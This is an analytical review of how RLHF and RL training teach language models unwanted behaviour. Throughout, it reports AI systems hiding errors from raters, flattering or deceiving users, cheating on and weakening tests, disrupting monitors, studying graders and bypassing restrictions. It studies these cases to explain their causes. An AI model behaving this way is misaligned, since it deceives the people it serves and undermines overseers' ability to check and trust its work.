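*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical analysis of raters who have incomplete information. In one example, an agent installs software and the rater sees only a log of the results. The agent can stop error messages from appearing in the log.

Suppose a working installation is worth 6 points, a failed one −5 if the log shows the error and −6 if it does not, and doing nothing is worth 0. If half of all attempts fail, an attempt with visible errors is worth 0.5 points on average and an attempt with hidden errors is worth 0. When the log is empty, the rater cannot tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. If they think there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, they value the empty log at −1.2. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 1.2 = 2.4 points, compared with 0.5 for leaving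 them visible. The incentive to hide errors disappears only if the rater thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above about 83%.

Lang and colleagues assume that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model but compare the returns they expect given what they saw. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF then finds the policy that looks best to the raters. Lang and colleagues prove that if this policy is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not look best, the learned policy has at least one of two faults relative to the truly best one. The first is deceptive inflation, where raters overestimate the learned policy's return more. The second is overjustification, where the learned policy sacrifices real return so that raters underestimate it less. As an example of overjustification, if an installer prints nothing when it succeeds, a suspicious rater may assume that the agent skipped the task.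 The agent can then earn a better rating by printing a long log that the rater would rather not read.

In four small simulations, standard RLHF never found the best policy. A version given the rater's exact beliefs found it in three of the four, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck. The simulations used exact choice probabilities, so neither randomly flipped choices nor a shortage of labels could have caused the failures.

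### Users who reward bad advice

Errors may also be concentrated among a few raters. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on approval from users simulated by other language models. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the highest- and lowest-rated ones, then collected more. When harmful behaviour could win approval from every user, the model learned it within a few rounds. For example, it told users who could not see a booking error that the booking had succeeded.

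Williams and colleagues then ran therapy-like conversations in which only 2% of the users were susceptible. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and they gave it good ratings when it encouraged harmful habits. The chatbot learned to encourage these users' harmful habits while giving the other users appropriate advice.

A simple calculation shows why reliable ratings from the majority did not prevent this. Suppose encouragement raises the rating by 1 for the 2% of users who are susceptible and lowers it by 1 for everyone else. Encouraging everyone changes the average rating by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, but encouraging only the susceptible users raises it by 0.02. If the model can tell the users apart, ratings from the other 98% do not correct its behaviour towards the susceptible users. A designer can therefore infer little about the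 harm from an average error rate without also knowing whether the errors correlate with something the model can detect.

Mixing ordinary safety data into the training had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the total. Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and instead learned to discourage users from booking at all. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the changes, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were no different from before training.

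In all these tasks, training credited behaviour that earned approval, so the fault lay in using approval as a substitute reward. The harmful behaviour also appeared in related tasks outside the training, which suggests that the model had learned more than a set of fixed replies. It could have learned either "agree with this kind of user" or "get good ratings". The users were simulated, and the experimenters designed some of them to reward bad advice, so the results cannot show how common the problem would be with real users. The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

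### How optimisation magnifies small errors

A reward model can be accurate for almost every answer and still be badly wrong about a few. Suppose one in 1,000 answers is worthless but gets the highest possible score. If the designer generates 10 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the result is worthless about 1% of the time. With 1,000 answers this rises to 63%, and with 5,000 to more than 99%. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, because it makes high-scoring answers more likely.

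The standard experiment on this problem comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters and trained other reward models on its labels. As they optimised a policy against one of these imperfect copies, the gold-standard score first rose and then fell. They called this overoptimisation. For reinforcement learning, the gain in true reward followed the formula

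$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its data. If α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7 and falls back to zero when d is about 7.4.

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods. Smaller models, and models kept closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation.

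Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of labels. They prove, for a simplified model of the problem, that the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

In this bound, σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of answers relevant to a given request. If pM is 1,000, the labels support a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations. A thousand times as many labels would raise this limit to only 5.4. Once K exceeds the logarithm in the formula, further optimisation cannot raise the limit, but it gives the policy more opportunities to exploit errors.

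To test the theory, Aouad and colleagues trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 labels from a 70-billion-parameter model. They measured the highest true reward reached when using these reward models to choose among up to 8,192 answers. The predicted relationship with the number of labels fitted well (R² between 0.95 and 0.99), although a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest reward model. The overall trend held when noise changed 33.6% of the labels. The experiment involved no human raters and did not train a policy.

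### When random noise matters

With plenty of labels and moderate optimisation, random noise mainly slows learning, much as missing feedback did in DQN-TAMER. None of the experiments with randomly flipped labels tested what a trained model pursues in new situations, but the calculations show why random noise alone should rarely reverse a preference.

When labels are scarce, random errors can make most of them wrong. Suppose everyone prefers polite answers, but each label has a 20% chance of being wrong. With 3 comparisons, the majority of labels is wrong about 10% of the time. With 11 comparisons this falls to about 1%, and with 21 to about 0.1%. Even a large dataset can contain only a few comparisons for an unusual kind of answer.

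If a reward model learns a rater's random mistake, it gives the same wrong score every time that kind of answer appears. The error is then systematic for the policy, and strong optimisation can make these answers common. Collecting more answers from the policy will not remove the error, but collecting new ratings of them might.

Random flips can also change the best policy without reversing any single preference, because they shrink large margins more than small ones. Suppose a cautious answer always scores 0, while a risky one scores +1 nine times out of ten and −10 otherwise. The risky answer is worth −0.1 on average, so the cautious answer is better. If raters compare each result with the cautious answer and 20% of their labels flip, the learned scores for the risky answer's two results become about +0.57 and −1.39. The risky answer then appears to be worth +0.37 on average. More labels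 would not fix this unless the designer estimated the flip rate and corrected for it.

A researcher could test whether an unwanted behaviour comes from random or systematic errors by collecting several separate sets of ratings and training a model on each. Random errors from scarce labels should produce different behaviours in different models, and averaging the reward models would weaken those behaviours. A behaviour that appears in every model more likely comes from something the raters share, such as a taste for long answers, or from the training method.

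## Observations of deployed and frontier systems

Companies' full-scale language models have also developed unwanted behaviour, some of it in products with hundreds of millions of users. This evidence is more realistic than evidence from simulations but harder to interpret, because nobody outside the company can retrain the model with a different reward or a more precise method of assigning credit.

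### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see a problem. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

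OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changes to memory, and newer data. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

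Changing the weights on the reward signals can reverse which answer gets the higher total reward, even if every signal stays the same. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. If the ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer gets 0.90 and the flattering one 0.64. If they count for 60%, the honest answer gets 0.70 and the flattering one 0.72.

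The model's flattery looks like the result of a substitute reward. User approval partly replaced what OpenAI wanted, so even a model with perfect credit assignment would have learned to flatter. OpenAI said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards flattery. But it blamed the combination of changes, and said that memory had made the effect worse in some cases. Retraining the model with each change removed in turn would show how much each contributed.

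OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the update, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. A user who rates advice right after reading it has not yet acted on it, much like the simulated customers in the RLHS experiments, who rated a shop assistant before seeing what they had bought. But some people may enjoy flattery just as much a month later, in which case delaying the rating would not help. OpenAI could test this by asking the same users to rate the same answers again after some weeks, then training one model on each set of ratings.

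Rewarding long-term satisfaction instead of a thumbs-up on a single reply would also make credit assignment harder, as with any real outcome that arrives late. A user may have received hundreds of replies by the time their satisfaction is measured after a month.

OpenAI's pre-release checks did not catch the problem. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which is much the same measure as the new reward. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

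It is unclear whether the model had acquired the goal of pleasing people. OpenAI says that the instructions it added on Sunday night mitigated much of the harm before the rollback. The flattery therefore depended at least partly on the model's instructions, which would be surprising if the model pursued approval above all else.

### Goblins and a personality reward

In a case from 2026, several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) summarises OpenAI's explanation that a reward model built to encourage a "Nerdy" persona gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned mischievous creatures than to similar outputs that did not. The language models learned to mention such creatures, and OpenAI then trained new models on some of their outputs, which reinforced the behaviour.

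The comparison between similar outputs, a kind of evidence missing from the GPT-4o case, suggests that mentioning goblins did earn more reward. If so, credit assignment in the language model's training was correct, but the reward was flawed. An error in credit assignment may instead have occurred when the reward model was trained. If it was trained on whole replies that someone had judged to be nerdy, and many of them happened to mention goblins, it could have learned to reward mentions of goblins when the rest of the reply had earned the judgment. The training examples would show whether the judges preferred goblins in their own right.

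Training later models on an earlier model's outputs makes it harder to trace where a habit came from. A later model can pick up the habit by imitation even if its own training never rewards it, so a researcher who looked only at that model's rewards would find nothing wrong.

### Cheating on software tasks

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models independently of their developers, reported in June 2025 that recent frontier models were reward hacking. One of its results, which Rogero reproduces, compares how often cheating occurred under different instructions:

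| Instruction | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original task | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

Each percentage could come from as few as 20 runs, in which case 95% is only three more runs than 80%. The table therefore does not show that asking for intended methods increased cheating. But cheating remained common under every instruction, so a simple misunderstanding of the task is unlikely.

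Later observations support the same conclusion. In a June 2026 review cited by Rogero, Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a standard set of programming problems. An auditing model classified 63% of the successful solutions as retrievals of a known answer. In a separate benchmark by Thaman, some models that did not cheat on ordinary tasks cheated on harder versions. Cheating also occurs outside tests. Transluce, a research group, examined transcripts of real programming sessions and found agents overstating their success or weakening the checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the transcripts contained severe cases.

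METR (2026) ran into the problem again in June 2026, when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task disallows. It detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model that it had tested in the same setup. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

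| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR also believes the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

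The designer of a training program faces the same choice about how to score an attempt. Counting cheating as success rewards it, and counting detected cheating as failure may still reward cheating that goes undetected. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds 10% of the time, a cheat always passes unless a monitor catches it, and the monitor catches 80% of cheats. Cheating then earns the reward 20% of the time, twice as often as honest work. The monitor would have to catch more than 90% of cheats for honest work to earn the reward more often, and even then the undetected cheats would receive positive credit.

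METR finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaves openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. If future models misbehave much less, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection.

All of this fits a substitute reward, in which training paid for passing tests and the models learned to pass them. But METR measured finished models, and the access that it lists for GPT-5.6 Sol includes the model's reasoning but no record of its training rewards. Applying METR's three scoring rules to the training runs would be more informative, since it would show what share of the rewarded successes were cheats. (OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR says that it did not change its conclusions as a result.)

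### Cheating that spread to other behaviour

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025) links cheating in training to behaviour elsewhere. The researchers told a language model about several ways to cheat on programming tests, either in its instructions or through invented documents in its earlier training. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, where the cheats worked, and tested it on unrelated tasks. Rogero reports that learning to cheat drastically increased deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed these behaviours from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

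Outsiders cannot examine Anthropic's training system, so a team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with public models and code. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, used four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. They rewarded the models mainly for passing the tests, and less for writing out their reasoning in the right format. Three cheats worked, including one that ended the program before the tests could run. When the instructions described the cheats but told the models not to use them, all four still learned to cheat in most training runs.

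In another version, the models learned about the cheats from about 70,000 invented documents, and the instructions said nothing about them. Only the two Olmo models, which come from a fully open project, learned to cheat in this version. The researchers trained each of them twice and then ran several tests of misbehaviour:

| Model and run | Framed a colleague | Disrupted a monitor |
|---|---|---|
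| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 15% | 15% |

On direct questions about alignment, the same models gave misaligned answers at most 7.5% of the time. Misalignment had therefore spread, but inconsistently across tests. The comparison models had the same training with the cheats disabled. The larger Olmo model was significantly more misaligned than its comparison model. The difference was less clear for the smaller Olmo model, whose comparison model had also drifted towards misalignment. The documents alone made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic had not found this effect in its own model.

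The cheating is a case of substitute reward, because the tests rewarded programs that did not solve the problem. The spread to other misbehaviour is harder to classify. Nobody rewarded the models for framing a colleague, so rewarding them for cheating must have changed something more general. A model rewarded for cheating could have learned a narrow habit of using three cheats, a tendency to seek high scores, or a tendency to behave badly. Golechha and colleagues suggest that three cheats are easy to memorise, and that a wider variety might force a model to learn something more general.

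Anthropic's results on framing support the explanation that reward alone does not determine how a behaviour generalises (underdetermination). Rogero describes inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat, but it develops much less misbehaviour of other kinds. If the same cheat earns the same reward with and without this statement, the difference must come from what else the model learns about cheating, for example that cheating is a way of following instructions.

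The reproduction weakens this conclusion. Golechha and colleagues tried six prompts on the smaller Olmo model, ranging from asking it not to cheat to asking it to cheat. The model learned to cheat under all of them, soonest when asked to. But it framed colleagues and disrupted monitors most under inoculation prompts, which are meant to reduce such behaviour. Each prompt had only one training run, at a setting where misbehaviour spread less in their other experiments, so this does not refute Anthropic's result. Rogero also notes that researchers do not have a good understanding of why inoculation works and have found gaps in its protection.

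The reproduction also provides evidence about rare success. Golechha and colleagues got more consistent cheating after they switched to harder problems and kept those that a capable model solved only about 5% of the time. The formula for GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question, suggests why. Suppose a model cheats successfully in 2% of its attempts. If its honest attempts succeed half the time, a successful cheat receives an advantage of about +1.0 in a large group. If they succeed 5% of the time, the advantage is about +3.7, and cheats make up 29% of all successes instead of 4%. Rare success can therefore teach a model to cheat faster even though the credit is accurate. (The experiment used a variant of GRPO and changed the set of problems as well as their difficulty, so it did not isolate this effect.)

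Another finding is closer to misplaced credit. In some runs, the model's written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem, but the model then cheated. This was more common when training included a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A reader who tested one of the released models reported that it cheated in all 20 runs even after he removed the reasoning entirely. If the reasoning doesn't affect the outcome, scoring the whole answer gives the reasoning zero credit on average, and the penalty would tend to keep it close to the starting model's. Golechha and colleagues suggest instead that the models had memorised the cheats, and caution that they compared only a few runs.

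### Agents that studied the scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers. Many of the agents had accidentally received tasks impossible to solve as intended. They also incorrectly believed that the scorer would reject a correct answer obtained in the wrong way.

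The agents' study of the scorer is evidence about what they were pursuing, because an agent trying only to find the answer would have had little reason to study it. The agents were being tested, not trained, so any tendency to seek a high score must have come from earlier training or from the task instructions. However, METR inferred the motive from the agents' messages and written reasoning, and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

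An experiment that Rogero cites tests the same tendency more directly. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, gave the OpenAI model o3 extra training on statements about what users, developers and the grading program preferred. They then tested the model on cases where human instructions conflicted with the grader's preferences. The model strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so at later stages of training. Ordinary tasks cannot show whether a model is following the user or the grader, because satisfying the grader usually also means doing what the user asked.

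Neither result shows that credit was misplaced, because an agent rewarded in training for passing the grader would learn to attend to the grader even if credit were assigned accurately. To demonstrate misplaced credit, a researcher would have to show that studying the grader received credit in training without raising the reward.

### Training on long tasks

If long delays distort what models learn, the effect should be most visible in models that work for hours or days before anyone scores the result. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such model, used internally, that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI had told it to post the results of one task only to an internal channel, but the model instead followed a public benchmark's instructions to post them on a public website. It spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions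 meant to stop it. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

OpenAI paused access to the model and tried to improve its behaviour. The company found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. Part of the problem in these cases may therefore have been a lack of skill rather than a wrong objective, because a model that has forgotten a restriction can break it while competently pursuing the user's goal.

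Forgetting cannot explain everything in the post, because in another case the model stated openly that it was getting around a security check. A simple test would be to stop the model just before it breaks a rule and ask it what the rule is. If it cannot answer, better memory should help. If it answers correctly and then breaks the rule anyway, forgetting is not the cause.

Delayed rewards could also contribute even if credit is assigned correctly. If breaking a rule in the third hour doesn't affect a score given in the twentieth, breaking it receives zero credit on average, while following any rule that slows the work makes reward harder to earn. OpenAI does not describe the rewards it used, how late they came or how it assigned credit, so its account doesn't favour this explanation over the others.

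### What the training records would show

Outsiders can see what a deployed model does, and sometimes its reasoning, but not the rewards used in training or how they were converted into credit. Researchers could find and correct the length bias in GRPO because the formula and several implementations were public. Outsiders can't do this for a company's unreleased training system.

Suppose a model has learned to edit the tests that are meant to check its programs. A researcher with the records could compare training runs on the same problem in which the model did and did not edit the tests. The average rewards and the average credit for the edit would then distinguish three cases:

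| Reward with the edit | Reward without it | Credit for the edit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | +0.6 | Substitute reward |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | +0.2 | Misplaced credit |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | The habit came from earlier training or from generalisation |

The comparison has to use the same problem, because a model may edit tests mainly when a problem is hard. The records should also cover earlier stages of training, since a behaviour that no longer gets any reward may once have been highly rewarded.

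According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent researchers to investigate whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs, whether it appeared suddenly and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

Even a clear finding of reward hacking would not show that delay was involved. Rogero mentions an image classifier that learned to detect pneumonia partly by recognising which hospital a chest scan came from, since some hospitals had more cases. It did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Every training image had its own label, so there was no delay over which to assign credit. (Rogero calls this reward hacking, but if the labels were right, underdetermination describes it better.)

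A company could test whether delayed rewards affect cheating by comparing how much its models learn to cheat on tasks that take minutes and on tasks that take hours. It would have to match the tasks for how often honest work succeeds and how easily the grader can be fooled, because long tasks tend to be harder to solve and to check.
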